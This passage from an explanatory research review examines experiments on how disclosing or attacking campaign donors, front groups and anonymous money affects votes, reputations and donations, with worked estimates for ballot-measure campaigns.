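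The instructions also hurt the campaign's reputation. People who read them considered its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it than people who saw only the AI label. Both differences were about a third of a point on the survey's rating scales. Those who read the instructions also rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier. About half of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained, so people could think worse of a campaign and still move toward its position.

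This experiment is better evidence about the effect of exposing a front group than about the effect of listing donors. People learned both that the campaign wanted to persuade them and that it had tried to hide this, and the design can't separate the effects of the two. When an ad names its donors openly, people learn about a financial interest but not about any deception.

### From a less persuasive ad to lost votes

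Most of these experiments measure how much disclosure reduces an ad's effect, and that effect limits how much a campaign can lose. In a hypothetical case, an ad raises support by 2 points among its viewers, and naming the donors halves that gain. The campaign then loses 1 point among viewers, or half a point across the electorate if half of all voters see the ad. It could lose more than the 2 points the ad gained only if the donor's name turned viewers against the campaign, as happened with the donors that Lesenyie's viewers distrusted.

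An attack on a campaign's donors doesn't have this limit. It can reach people who never saw the campaign's ads and reduce support the campaign had before it started advertising.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of attacking a campaign's funders. Two included ads that attacked funders or special interests, but everyone who watched either ad saw its attack. The ad against Erickson attacked his "special interests", and one of the ads shown to Lesenyie's students claimed that "big oil" was behind Proposition 26. Dowling and colleagues suspect that the line about special interests made their disclaimers matter less, because it had already got viewers thinking about outside money.

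A hostile ad could do more damage than a list of donors, but viewers may also discount it because it comes from the other side.

People were also easier to influence in these experiments than they would be in a real campaign. Lesenyie points out that studies of political ads often use invented candidates, groups or policy debates, so participants have few existing opinions that would make them resist the ads. Funding information may matter much less when voters also know a candidate's party or have a view on the policy.

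Participants typically saw a single ad and learned about its funding once. Repetition could make an obscure donor as recognisable as a party. It could also make people stop noticing who paid, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think might happen with disclosures on chatbots. Sponsors also had no chance to reply. A real campaign could point to its other supporters or explain why the donor cares about the issue, which might win back some of the lost support.

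Finally, people gave their opinions soon after seeing the ad, whereas voters may see one weeks before an election. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) found in an experiment that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but became less sceptical over time as they stopped connecting the content with its source. If the same happens with political ads, a disclosure that halves an ad's effect on the day people see it will make less difference by the time they vote.

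The same kind of forgetting could help the attacker. Voters might at first dismiss a claim about Lyft's money because it came from the opposing campaign, then remember the claim on election day without remembering who made it.

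## Whether funding information changes votes once party and policy are known

In a real election, people usually know a candidate's party or have an opinion on a proposal before they hear about donors. That knowledge or opinion can settle a vote so firmly that information about funding hardly matters. This reduction in the effect of funding information is called swamping.

### How swamping works

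A standard model of voting gives each voter a score for how strongly they lean toward a candidate. Zero means that the voter is undecided, and a positive score means that they lean toward the candidate. The score is on the log-odds scale, which converts into a probability like this:

**chance of voting for the candidate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))**

Suppose voters learn that a candidate's money comes mostly from small donors, and this adds 0.4 to everyone's score.

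| Voter | Score before | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent | −3 | 4.7% | 6.9% | +2.2 points |
| Undecided | 0 | 50% | 59.9% | +9.9 points |
| Strong supporter | 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | +1.5 points |

The cue has the same weight for all three voters. It has little effect on the strong supporter's chance of voting for the candidate because that person was almost certain to do so anyway. An attack has the reverse effect, so subtracting 0.4 lowers the undecided voter's chance to 40% but the strong supporter's only to 93%.

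If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and the rest divides evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents, the cue shifts overall support by about 2.6 points, which can decide a close race. In an experiment where nobody knows the candidates and everyone starts at 50%, the same cue would shift support by 9.9 points. Even if the experiment measured people's reactions perfectly, it would overstate the effect on the election nearly fourfold.

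### A test with invented candidates

Candidates often talk about their own funding. Bernie Sanders, for example, repeatedly told voters in 2016 that the average donation to the campaign was $27. The political scientist Thomas Robinson tested whether such facts change votes in the experiment behind Durham University's *Information about political funding unlikely to sway voters*. The 390 participants lived in American states that hold votes on ballot initiatives. They chose between pairs of invented candidates for governor in a conjoint experiment, which varied five facts about each candidate's money at random:

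- the total raised
- the average donation
- the share that came from the largest donor
- whether the largest donor was an individual, a corporation, a labour union or a political advocacy group, or had an undisclosed identity
- whether most of the money came from inside the state

Half the participants saw only these facts. The other half also saw each candidate's party, ideology and political experience.

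Funding clearly mattered to the people who saw no other information about the candidates. They avoided candidates who depended heavily on one donor, had a high average donation or raised most of their money in other states. They favoured candidates whose largest donor was a union and disliked those whose largest donor was a corporation. It made no difference if the largest donor was a political advocacy group or was undisclosed.

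Most of these effects disappeared among people who also saw the candidates' party, ideology and experience. The effect of union money fell to about a tenth of its original size. Only the preference for money raised within the state remained statistically significant, at about a third of its original size.

If party and policy information simply outweighed the financial facts, every funding cue should shrink by roughly the same proportion, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the union effect. Participants who saw only financial facts may also have taken union money as a hint that the candidate was a Democrat, a hint that those who were told the party didn't need. However, Republicans who saw only financial facts also seemed to lean toward union-funded candidates, which counts against this explanation, although there were too few Republicans to be confident about that.

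The sample is one of the study's main weaknesses. About 46% of participants were Democrats and only 15% were Republicans, partly because Robinson first invited people from states that use initiatives often, several of them on the Democratic-leaning West Coast. The results are therefore a poor guide to how Republicans, or a whole state, would react to a corporate donor, though the imbalance doesn't bias the comparison between the two randomly chosen halves.

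Participants also saw general donor labels such as "corporation", while a real attack would name Lyft or PG&E and explain what the company stood to gain. Robinson used general labels partly because pairs of candidates would otherwise often have shared a named donor, which might have confused people. The experiment is a fair test of whether voters dislike corporate money in general, but it provides little evidence about how they react to money from a company they already dislike.

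Robinson also estimated the effect of each financial fact separately. A corporation that supplies 90% of a campaign's money might do more damage than the separate effects of corporate funding and a 90% share added together. Attacks like the one on Lyft rely on this combination, but detecting any extra effect from it would have taken a much larger sample.

Other features of the design exaggerated the effect of money. The experiment used very large differences in dollar amounts to provoke a reaction, including average donations of $1 million, which would exceed some states' contribution limits. Participants also knew nothing about the candidates' records or campaign promises.

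### Four ballot proposals

Ballot measures carry no party label, so funding information might influence votes on them more. Robinson's participants also voted on a bond for sewage works, a tax on carbon emissions, marijuana legalisation and a higher minimum wage. For each proposal, they read a title and a short description and saw the finances of both the yes and no campaigns.

When Robinson combined the four votes, only the geographic origin of the money had a significant effect. Participants again favoured the side that raised most of its money within the state. Robinson explains the lack of other significant effects by arguing that the policy itself far outweighs information about funding, so people who have wanted legal marijuana for years will vote for it whoever pays for the campaign.

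This explanation is plausible, but the ballot experiment tests it less directly than the candidate experiment does. Every participant read what the proposals would do, so Robinson could not compare their reactions to the money with those of people who hadn't. Participants might also have paid less attention to a table of finances when they had a policy to think about.

The results for individual proposals give some support to Robinson's explanation. None of the financial facts affected support for marijuana or the carbon tax, and only money from within the state mattered for the minimum wage. On the sewage bond, which few people would have had firm views about, a campaign gained support if it had a large total raised or a low average donation. But with five kinds of financial fact and four proposals, one or two results could easily be statistically significant by chance. Most of the differences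 between proposals were too small to be sure of.

Robinson's average covers all participants, so there could still be a moderate effect among the best-informed. In Boudreau and MacKenzie's survey on real initiatives, donor information swayed only the best-informed people.

The sewage bond is probably the more useful precedent for an attacker. Many measures concern subjects such as dialysis clinics or the rules for property tax elections, and a voter who has never thought about the subject starts out about equally likely to vote yes or no.

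### The penalty for out-of-state money

The preference for local money is the most robust result in Robinson's study. It appeared in the candidate experiment, with and without party labels, and in the ballot experiment. When participants saw only financial facts, the preference was large among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Robinson suggests that voters see out-of-state money as interference in their state's affairs, but doesn't explain why this cue kept its effect when the others lost theirs. One possible reason is that a party label can't replace it. Union money is a clue to a candidate's politics, but the party label is a clearer one. Both Democrats and Republicans raise money in other states, so voters who know a candidate's party still learn something new from where the donations come from.

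An opponent would therefore probably gain more by attacking Richard Uihlein's money in California, or Tom Steyer's in Arizona, as out-of-state money than by complaining about rich donors in general. A national organisation that funds campaigns in many states can face the same attack in nearly all of them.

The experiment compared campaigns that raised most of their money inside the state with campaigns that raised most of it outside, so it can't show whether a campaign that gets 30% of its money from elsewhere would lose any support. It also didn't include a reply from the campaign, which could point out that its opponents are from out of state too. This is often true when both sides have national backers.

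### When voters share a candidate's party

Knowing a candidate's party didn't remove the effect of funding in two experiments by Dowling and Miller (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations*. Both described an invented candidate for Congress and randomly varied the candidate's party and main source of money. In October 2010, the first asked people how likely they would be to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper's supplementary material gives the averages for 756 people, including these:

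| Candidate's party | Money from individuals | Money from individuals and interest groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 57 | 50 | 7 |
| Same as respondent's | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Different from respondent's | 33 | 26 | 7 |

Interest-group money lowered the candidate's support by about the same amount with or without the party label. Each row compares only about 110 to 125 people, so chance could explain any one of the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 8 points across all respondents.

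Party had about six times the effect of the money. A candidate funded by individuals scored 41 points higher among people of the candidate's own party than among people of the other party.

These results are compatible with Robinson's because Dowling and Miller's respondents rated one candidate at a time, while Robinson's had to choose between two. Someone whose rating of their own party's candidate falls from 74 to 68 will almost certainly still vote for that candidate if they rate the opponent at 33. Voters can therefore lose enthusiasm for a candidate without changing their votes, though that loss might matter in other ways, for example by making them less willing to volunteer or donate.

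The second experiment ran online in early 2012, with 1,463 people in the analysis. The candidate had raised $1.3 million. Some people learned nothing about its source, while others learned, for example, that $700,000 had come from interest groups or from individual citizens. Participants rated their intention to vote for the candidate on a scale from −3 to +3.

Telling people that a candidate's money came from interest groups, rather than saying nothing about its source, lowered voting intention by 0.34 among people who shared the candidate's party and by 0.62 among people of the other party. The difference between these drops could be due to chance. If it is real, the attack works best on people who were already unlikely to vote for the candidate. Saying that the money came from individuals did not clearly raise voting intention in either group, so a candidate has more to lose from interest-group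 money than to gain from individual donors.

Some people also read that the candidate was a college graduate and small business owner who was married with two children and wanted to grow the economy. This short biography reduced the gap between individual and interest-group money from 0.78 to 0.21 among people of the candidate's party, and from 0.86 to 0.57 among people of the other party. With around 60 people in each group, only the first reduction is borderline significant, but it suggests that even ordinary biographical facts can weaken the effect of a funding cue.

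Party sometimes changed the direction of the effect. In the 2010 experiment, people rated a candidate of their own party 70 points if the candidate spent money made in business and 60 if the money was inherited. They rated a candidate of the other party 23 points for business money and 35 for inherited money. A boast about a self-made fortune may therefore help a candidate only among people who are already sympathetic.

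Support from anonymous donors also seems to hurt candidates when voters know the candidates' party. According to Wood's summary of *The Role of Dark Money Disclosure on Candidate Evaluations and Viability* (Rhodes, Franz and colleagues, 2019), party was a more powerful cue than disclosure, and dark money support still hurt candidates in a general election, though somewhat less. Like Dowling and Miller, Rhodes and colleagues asked people to judge each candidate separately, so the results are clearer evidence of damage to a candidate's reputation than of lost votes.

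### Anonymous donors in a primary

Voters in a primary choose among candidates from their own party, so they can't use the party label to decide. In 2022, Wood published two survey experiments on primaries for an open state senate seat.

The first had 504 respondents and two invented candidates, Julia Johnson and Pearl Conley. Everyone saw a score for each candidate's ideology. Johnson's matched the respondent's own, while Conley's was 20 points away on a 100-point scale. Some respondents also saw grades from a nonpartisan transparency group. Johnson got a C because independent groups that supported her let their donors remain anonymous. Conley got an A because she and her supporting groups disclosed more than the law required.

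The grades lowered Johnson's average on the vote measure by about 9 points, from roughly 55 to 46, and raised Conley's by about 4. Johnson lost support even though the groups had broken no law and she had not hidden any donors herself. The measure records how likely people said they were to vote for each candidate, so a 9-point drop doesn't mean that 9% of voters switched.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the drop came from anonymous donors alone. Everyone who saw Johnson's C also saw Conley's A, and the contrast may have made Johnson look worse. A grade from neutral experts is also more credible than the same complaint from a rival campaign.

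The experiment was designed to test whether people would give up a candidate they agreed with, but respondents who saw no grades rated the two candidates about the same despite their ideological difference. The 9-point effect is therefore close to what funding information does when voters have little else to base their choice on.

The most liberal and most conservative respondents reacted most strongly against Johnson. Conley gained mainly among respondents who called themselves middle of the road, whose average on the vote measure rose by about 10 points. A campaign that publishes its donors to impress moderates may therefore do little to calm its more ideological critics.

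Wood's second experiment made policy harder to ignore. In spring 2019, 1,490 people gave their views on barring state police from asking about immigration status and on requiring comprehensive sex education in public schools. One to two weeks later, in a conjoint experiment, they chose one candidate from each of six pairs. The profiles showed the candidates' positions on both policies, their professional background, how persuasive they were, how well they grasped the issues and several facts about their funding.

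Respondents were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who had discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors than candidates who had accepted it. The advantage was similar among Democrats (7 points) and Republicans (5 points).

The advantage also held when respondents disagreed with the candidate. Wood divided the profiles by how far the candidate's position was from the respondent's. The advantage stayed between about 4 and 7 points, except at complete disagreement, where there were too few profiles for a reliable estimate.

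This is consistent with swamping, because the logistic model predicts much the same thing. Suppose disagreement over immigration lowers a candidate's chance of winning a respondent's vote from 50% to 35%. A cue worth 0.4 on the log-odds scale would still raise that chance by 9.5 points, compared with 9.9 for an undecided voter. Swamping is severe only when a voter is nearly certain, and a single policy disagreement between candidates of the same party rarely makes anyone that certain. Wood also measured the distance between voter and candidate, whereas swamping depends on how different the two candidates are from each other. If a voter disagrees equally with both candidates, the candidates' funding can still decide the vote.

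Respondents penalized candidates more for breaking campaign finance rules than for accepting legal but anonymous support. They were about 12 points less likely to choose a candidate who had missed filing deadlines or failed to report some contributions than one who had complied. They treated the two violations alike, although filing late is usually less serious than failing to report a contribution. Doing more than the law required, such as publishing a map of donors' locations, made respondents only about 2 points more likely to choose a candidate.

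An opponent who finds a filing error may therefore have a better line of attack than one who can only complain about who the donors are. Some evidence from real elections supports this too. Wood cites earlier research with Grose on random audits by the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law. Incumbents whose audits revealed violations lost support at a later election.

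A newer experiment shows that the penalty can also depend on the candidate. Dudley and Neff (2025), in *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, described primary candidates to 1,666 people online and varied their race, gender and funding. Some candidates had refused money from political action committees, or PACs, which raise and spend money for candidates on behalf of businesses, unions and other groups. On average, participants rated candidates who refused this money as more ethical, less corrupt and more capable of winning. Nearly all of the benefit went to white candidates. Refusing the money did not significantly improve a black woman's ratings on any measure, and the only clear change for a black man was that he seemed less likely to work for donors.

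Dudley and Neff measured impressions of the candidates, not votes. But if the pattern holds for attacks, the average effect across all candidates would poorly predict the effect on any particular one.

### Why the results on anonymous donors differ

Robinson found no significant drop in support for a candidate whose largest donor was undisclosed, while Wood found that anonymous donors reduced a candidate's support. Three differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

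Wording probably matters most. Robinson's participants saw the phrase "identity not disclosed" in a table of financial facts. They may have seen this as normal, since American campaigns don't have to name people who give small amounts. People in Wood's first experiment were told that groups were letting their donors stay anonymous, and were shown a bad grade for it. Robinson accepts that the label was a weak cue and suggests testing one that presents the secrecy as deliberate. In the disclaimer experiment by Dowling and colleagues, a short clause about undisclosed donors also did little to weaken an ad.

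The type of election matters too. Robinson's candidates for governor could belong to different parties, while Wood's always ran in the same primary. But this difference can't be the full explanation, because Robinson found no penalty for undisclosed donors even among participants who never saw a party label.

The candidates in Robinson's experiment could also be much further apart politically. A participant might have had to choose between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican, and most people would make that choice without considering the candidates' funding. Respondents in Wood's experiments chose between candidates with broadly similar politics, and in the first experiment they barely noticed the ideological gap.

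The studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. Robinson's experiment used five labels for the largest donor, so each appeared on roughly 400 of the profiles without party information. Two groups of that size can differ by about 7 points by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty as large as the 6-point advantage in Wood's second study.

The comparison groups also differed. Robinson compared undisclosed donors to individual donors. Wood's second study compared candidates who had accepted support from groups with anonymous donors to candidates who had discouraged it. Some of those 6 points may therefore be a reward for discouraging such support rather than a penalty for secrecy.

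An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to a primary or a general election and varying whether a group "has not disclosed" or "refuses to disclose" its donors. Until someone runs one, the safest reading is that simply saying a group's donors are undisclosed does little harm, while an explicit accusation can hurt a candidate whose rival is similar in other ways.

### How far one mailing can move real votes

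All of these studies used invented candidates or proposals. The Oregon field experiment by Rogers and Middleton gives a sense of how much one campaign mailing can change real votes. The mailing didn't attack anyone's donors, so the experiment is only a benchmark for effect size.

The experiment covered 320,921 registered voters, about 18% of the state's electorate. Targeted households received an average of 1.2 guides. Across all twelve measures, the guides moved the margin by about 3.5 points in the intended direction, which equals 1.75 points of vote share if the change came from people switching sides.

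The invented cue from the start of this section looks strong by comparison. It moved the electorate by 2.6 points when only a tenth of voters were undecided, assuming everyone heard it.

The guides had no clear effect on two measures, both of which passed with more than 70% of the vote. This might be partly because most voters had probably already made up their minds. But low reach could explain the result just as well, since these measures appeared in only one of the five versions of the guide, which went to about a fifth of the targeted households.

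Defend Oregon, the committee behind the guides, used a commercial database to predict each household's politics and chose which version to send accordingly. Only the 14% of households it classed as progressive got a version naming its well-known progressive partners. Just over half got one designed to look especially even-handed, and nearly a third got one that presented the measures in terms of government waste and taxes. Many recipients therefore saw little linking the guide to one political side. An opponent who told them about the partners and donors might have weakened the guide's effect.

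Rogers and Middleton estimate that the guide cost $1.84 for each vote it added to the margin on each measure, compared with about $40 per vote for a mailing about a candidate's position on abortion in Oregon's Senate race that year. Much of the difference comes from dividing the cost of one guide among twelve measures. A guide that covered a single measure and worked equally well would have cost about $22 per vote. That is still cheaper than the Senate mailing, which is consistent with swamping because the measures had no party labels, but two mailings are too few to establish a rule.

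Oregon also suited this kind of campaign unusually well because everyone there votes by mail, so people could fill in their ballots at home with the guide beside them. A leaflet attacking a donor would have the same advantage there, but a smaller one in a state where most people vote at a polling place.

A mailed donor-source attack would probably move fewer votes than the guides did. The guides summarised each measure and recommended a vote, whereas an attack on donors gives voters only an indirect reason to oppose the measure. A reasonable estimate is half a point to 1.5 points of vote share on a measure that few people have thought about, and close to zero on one like marijuana legalisation. An attack on out-of-state money might move more votes on either kind of measure. The two measures that the guides apparently defeated lost by 2.1 points and 1 point, so a change of about 1.1 points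 in vote share would have reversed either result.

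## What an astroturf charge does to an advocacy group's reputation and donors

An attack on a campaign's donors can hurt the group behind the campaign even if it changes hardly any votes. The group needs people to trust it in its next campaign too, and donors may stop giving if they expect opponents to attack them by name.

Most experiments on this subject test the astroturf charge where it is strongest, when a company really did hide behind a group with a misleading name.

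### Exposing a real front group

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested both a hidden campaign and its exposure. They used three real organisations that they classed as front groups. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed federal limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter. The 204 participants were students who favoured government action on the issue they read about. The experiment took four weeks:

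- In the first week, students gave their opinions of the issue, the group and one of its corporate sponsors (ExxonMobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola).
- In the second, they read either a general warning about front groups or an unrelated editorial about swearing in politics.
- In the third, they read a press release from the group that kept the sponsor hidden.
- In the fourth, they read a news story that revealed the sponsor and the group's real aims.

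All scores in this table are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release made the group look more credible and reduced support for the policy it opposed. The news story then lowered the group's credibility by nearly a full point, but moved opinion on the issue by only 0.21 points.

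The figures in Pfau and colleagues' study support their conclusion that exposing a front group completely cancels its campaign's influence, but only for the 57% of students who had read the warning. Among the other 88 students, support for government action fell from 5.51 to 5.13 after the press release and rose to 5.27 after the news story, recovering a little over a third of the loss.

But the press release may not have caused the whole loss. The researchers picked students who started out with favourable opinions, and unusually high scores tend to fall when people answer the same questions again. A comparison group that never saw the press release would have shown how much of the loss would have happened anyway.

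In another experiment, people who used astroturf websites about global warming became less certain about its causes, and about the role of humans, than people who used grassroots websites. The two kinds of website also presented different views, so the result doesn't show how much the hidden sponsorship contributed.

### How much of the damage comes from deception

In 2013, Switzerland voted on an initiative to ban signing bonuses and termination payments for senior executives. Economiesuisse, the country's main business federation, spent eight million francs opposing it. A few weeks before the vote, an advert from a student job agency circulated at the University of Zurich. It offered students work posing online as "critical citizens" who disliked the initiative, using fake email accounts. The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the federation's campaign. Economiesuisse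 denied any involvement.

Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, used this story in an experiment with business students at a German university. Some read a version set in an invented country. Others read about a real student association that worked with the business federation to argue against the same proposal.

Students who read about the fake citizens gave the organisation an average of 2.82 out of 7 for trust, compared with 3.58 among those who read about the student association. They also rated it less authentic (3.30 versus 3.74), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

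A business federation was involved in both stories, so the 0.76-point gap roughly measures how much the deception reduced trust. The honest partnership still scored below the midpoint of the scale, but the experiment can't show whether the federation's involvement hurt the student association, because nobody rated an association campaigning alone.

Only 82 of the 220 students in the target group gave usable answers, partly because Lock and Seele removed people who hadn't understood the study. These losses would distort the comparison if sceptical readers of one story were more likely to be left out than sceptical readers of the other.

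### Whether other groups lose trust too

Sociologists have generally held that people trust advocacy organisations to represent their constituents. *Poisoning the Well* (Walker and Le, 2022) argues that astroturfing harms this trust, which would hurt honest groups as well as fake ones.

Lock and Seele's results are consistent with this. Students who thought such practices were common trusted the organisation less, whichever story they read, but this belief explained only about a tenth of the variation in trust. General cynicism might also explain both the belief and the distrust, in which case neither causes the other.

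The front-group experiment gives some reason to think that suspicion doesn't spread easily to other groups. Some students read a warning, headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead", that used statistics and anecdotes to describe how front groups deceive people. A week later, they rated the group behind the press release about the same as students who hadn't read the warning, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 0.3 points. If a long warning doesn't noticeably reduce trust in an actual front group, it probably does little harm to an honest one.

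A scandal involving a similar organisation might damage an advocacy group more than a general warning about astroturfing would. If newspapers reveal that an oil company controls one environmental group, readers may wonder whether the same is true of others.

Even a small effect on each group could add up across a movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposing one group lowers trust in it by one point and lowers trust in each of 20 similar groups by a tenth of a point. Together, the similar groups lose two points, twice as much as the group at fault.

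### Warning people in advance

The warning tested inoculation, the idea that people resist persuasion better if they first meet a weak version of it along with a rebuttal. It seemed to protect students' opinions on the issue. After the press release, support for government action fell by 0.17 points among students who had read the warning and by 0.38 among those who hadn't. Pfau and colleagues call the protection modest, since the warning explained only about 2% of the variation in students' opinions at that stage.

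Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Harrison (2013) notes that a 2010 study by Robertson and colleagues didn't find that inoculation protected people against front groups. But Boman (2023) cites 2013 work by Miller and colleagues in which inoculation did help against attacks sponsored by such groups.

An advocacy group that expects an astroturf charge could tell its supporters what opponents are likely to say and answer it first. Einwiller and Johar (2013) recommend this to companies facing accusations. They consider it more promising than a later denial, because research has found that denying false information is ineffective once it has spread. When an accusation is true, a company can also reveal the facts before its critics do.

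For an advocacy group, that would mean publishing the grants it receives and explaining what control, if any, the funder has over its work. Doing so would probably protect the group from attacks more than win it support, since Wood found that voters barely reward candidates for disclosing more than the law requires.

### When a foundation is open about its role

Many advocacy groups take money from foundations that announce their grants. An experiment from summer 2016 matches this situation more closely than the studies of front groups do. In it, 591 American adults read an invented news story about a state senator, Hartman, who had introduced a bill to tie colleges' state funding to results such as graduation rates.

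Some versions of the story said the Gates Foundation had written the bill. Others named Complete College America, a less famous education nonprofit, or mentioned no outside author. Half of the versions also quoted a university president who opposed the bill, arguing that it would hurt regional universities and community colleges most and lead colleges to lower their standards or turn away risky students.

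The table shows how naming each nonprofit changed people's answers on a five-point scale, compared with a story that named no outside author.

| | Gates, no critic | Gates, with critic | Complete College America, no critic | Complete College America, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy would be effective | +0.67 | −0.19 | +0.36 | +0.15 |
| Support for the senator | +0.44 | −0.06 | +0.37 | +0.22 |
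| The senator is "bought and paid for by special interests" | −0.09 | +0.36 | −0.17 | +0.13 |

The Gates Foundation's name helped both the bill and the senator when there was no critic. This advantage disappeared when a critic spoke against the bill, and people became more likely to agree that special interests had bought the senator. The critic attacked only the policy and never mentioned the foundation or its money.

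The foundation's involvement didn't clearly reduce support for the bill. The small negative figures for the policy and the senator could easily be due to chance. Mentioning Complete College America had no significant effect once the critic appeared.

So a famous foundation may be an asset while a proposal is uncontroversial but make its political allies look suspect once the proposal is contested. An explicit attack on the foundation's money might increase that suspicion, but the experiment didn't include one.

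The Gates Foundation had written the bill itself, a much more direct role than paying some of the salaries at a group that supports it, so a grant to an advocacy group should also cause less suspicion. People who read about a nonprofit also had to identify it correctly as the bill's author before they could continue, whereas many real voters would never notice a grant.

### What carries over from front groups to open grants

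The news story in the front-group experiment revealed who had funded the group, that the group had misled people about its backers, and that it wanted roughly the opposite of what its name suggested. If a group has declared its grants and is honest about its aims, a truthful opponent can use only the first of these three facts, its funding, against it.

Lock and Seele's experiment suggests that deception accounts for most of the damage when a front group is exposed. Deception lowered trust in their organisation by 0.76 points, and exposure lowered the credibility of the front groups in the other study by 0.97 points. If deception accounted for 0.76 of those 0.97 points, a group that had been open about its funding would lose only about 0.2. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different questions and students. A reasonable guess is that an accurate attack on a declared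 grant does between a fifth and a half as much damage to a group's reputation as the exposure of a real front group.

If people believe a false charge of astroturfing, they may react as if the group had deceived them, and this discount would then disappear. None of these experiments tested a false accusation or a reply to one. A published list of grants would at least give reporters an easy way to check the claim.

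A group with a publicly disclosed grant from a disliked billionaire could lose more than this estimate suggests, because naming distrusted donors turned viewers in Lesenyie's study against an ad's argument.

### Whether publicity deters small donors

An attack can also make people less willing to give. After California voted on same-sex marriage in 2008, a website called eightmaps.com used public records to map donors to the campaign against it. Donors reported death threats, vandalism, boycotts of their businesses and harassing emails, according to La Raja's *Political Participation and Civic Courage*.

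La Raja used a 2011 survey of 1,000 American adults to test whether publicity discourages small donations. The survey asked people how much they would give, from nothing to $2,500, to a local candidate who closely shared their political views. One randomly chosen group saw only this question. Three other groups also read that donors' names would appear on the internet, with one group told this applied to every donation, another to donations above $50, and the third to donations above $100.

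Disclosure had no clear effect on whether people in general would donate. But when it applied only to donations above $50, the average amount fell from $101 to $48. Fewer people chose $100, and more chose $25 or $50.

There are reasons to doubt that publicity halves donations. If people dislike publicity, they should react most strongly when every donation is public, but that version had no clear effect on the average amount. Mentioning $50 may have made it seem like a normal sum to give. The average also depends heavily on a few generous answers, since with about 245 people in each group, a single pledge of $2,500 raises it by about $10.

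People who felt that their politics were very different from those of their family, co-workers and neighbours reacted more strongly. The share of them willing to give anything fell by 37 percentage points when every donation was public. This makes sense, because they have the most to lose if the people around them find out. But the group had only 111 people, divided among the four versions of the question, so the true effect could be much smaller.

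Moderates also seemed to reduce their pledges more than people with strong views. Under the $50 rule, the average pledge fell by $105 among moderates and by a statistically insignificant $60 among strong liberals and conservatives. If that difference is real, publicity could leave a group with a more ideological set of donors, which would make it easier for opponents to portray it as extreme.

La Raja also compared real donations across states. Donations of up to $100 to lower-house candidates came to $0.35 per eligible voter in states that required disclosure at $50 or below, and $0.45 in states where disclosure started at $100. Chance could explain the gap, and the states differ in many other ways.

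### The field experiment that never happened

In *Disclosing Disclosure*, Carpenter, Primo and colleagues (2014) wanted to test how a disclosure notice affects actual donations. They asked 1,063 candidates in the 2012 congressional elections to post one on their donation pages for two weeks. It would have told people that the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone giving $200 or more would appear in searchable online databases. The researchers planned to compare donations to candidates who posted the notice with donations to those who didn't.

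Only 78 candidates replied and 21 agreed, too few to run the experiment. Most of those who agreed had little chance of winning. They averaged 13% of the vote, and only one already held office.

About a quarter of those who gave reasons worried about scaring donors away. One candidate compared posting the notice to cutting their own throat, because they already had enough trouble getting even $5 from supporters.

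Carpenter and colleagues take the refusals as a sign that disclosure may do campaigns real harm. Candidates know a lot about what puts donors off, so their fears deserve some weight. But at most about 20 campaigns can have expressed this fear, and 985 never replied. Campaigns have many other reasons to ignore an email from researchers a few weeks before an election. A candidate might also avoid the notice because it could hurt the campaign, even if they didn't expect it to hurt much.

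The researchers also cite an earlier survey by Carpenter, in which 82% of respondents favoured disclosure in general but 56% opposed releasing their own name, address and occupation. A majority said they would think twice before giving to a ballot measure campaign if their name and address would become public, though people who think twice often give anyway.

All of these studies concern legally required disclosure. An attack on a group's funding usually singles out a few large donors rather than people who gave $50, so it should deter small donors less than a website like eightmaps.com did. An attack might even help a group raise money if its supporters rally to defend it, but none of these studies tested that.

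### Large donors and foundations

There is very little evidence on how large donors react. La Raja asked only about amounts up to $2,500, and no experiment appears to have tested people or foundations that give millions. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2013 research agenda in which John Fortier and Michael Malbin listed the effect of disclosure on individual and institutional donors as an unanswered question.

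Companies that sell to the public have the clearest reason to withdraw their funding. In the front-group experiment, exposure lowered the corporate sponsors' credibility to about half a point below its starting level. A foundation has no customers to lose, but it may worry about its reputation and legal position. Leaders of American charities are often reluctant to get involved in policy because they fear losing their tax-exempt status or seeming too political.

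A billionaire who is already famous for political giving has less privacy to lose. Other wealthy people use dark money groups, presumably in part to stay anonymous, but they might still give if they couldn't do it secretly.

How large donors react matters a great deal because many groups depend on only a few of them. Seven donors supplied 80% of Defend Oregon's budget. If they had given equal amounts, losing one would have cost the committee about 11% of its income. Halving small donors' contributions would have cost it only 10%, even if they had supplied all of the remaining 20%.

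## Public-health ballot measures whose funders were attacked

Election results on tobacco, sugary drinks and guns are hard to interpret because opponents choose which donors to attack. Depending on their choice, the same attack can appear to have hurt the targeted campaign more than it did, or even to have helped it.

In an invented example, an attack always lowers a measure's vote share by 2 points. If opponents attack measures that were heading for 49% and ignore those heading for 56%, the attacked measures average 47%, and the attacks seem to have lowered support by 9 points. If they instead attack measures heading for 58% and ignore those heading for 52%, the attacked measures average 56%, and the attacks seem to have raised support by 4 points.

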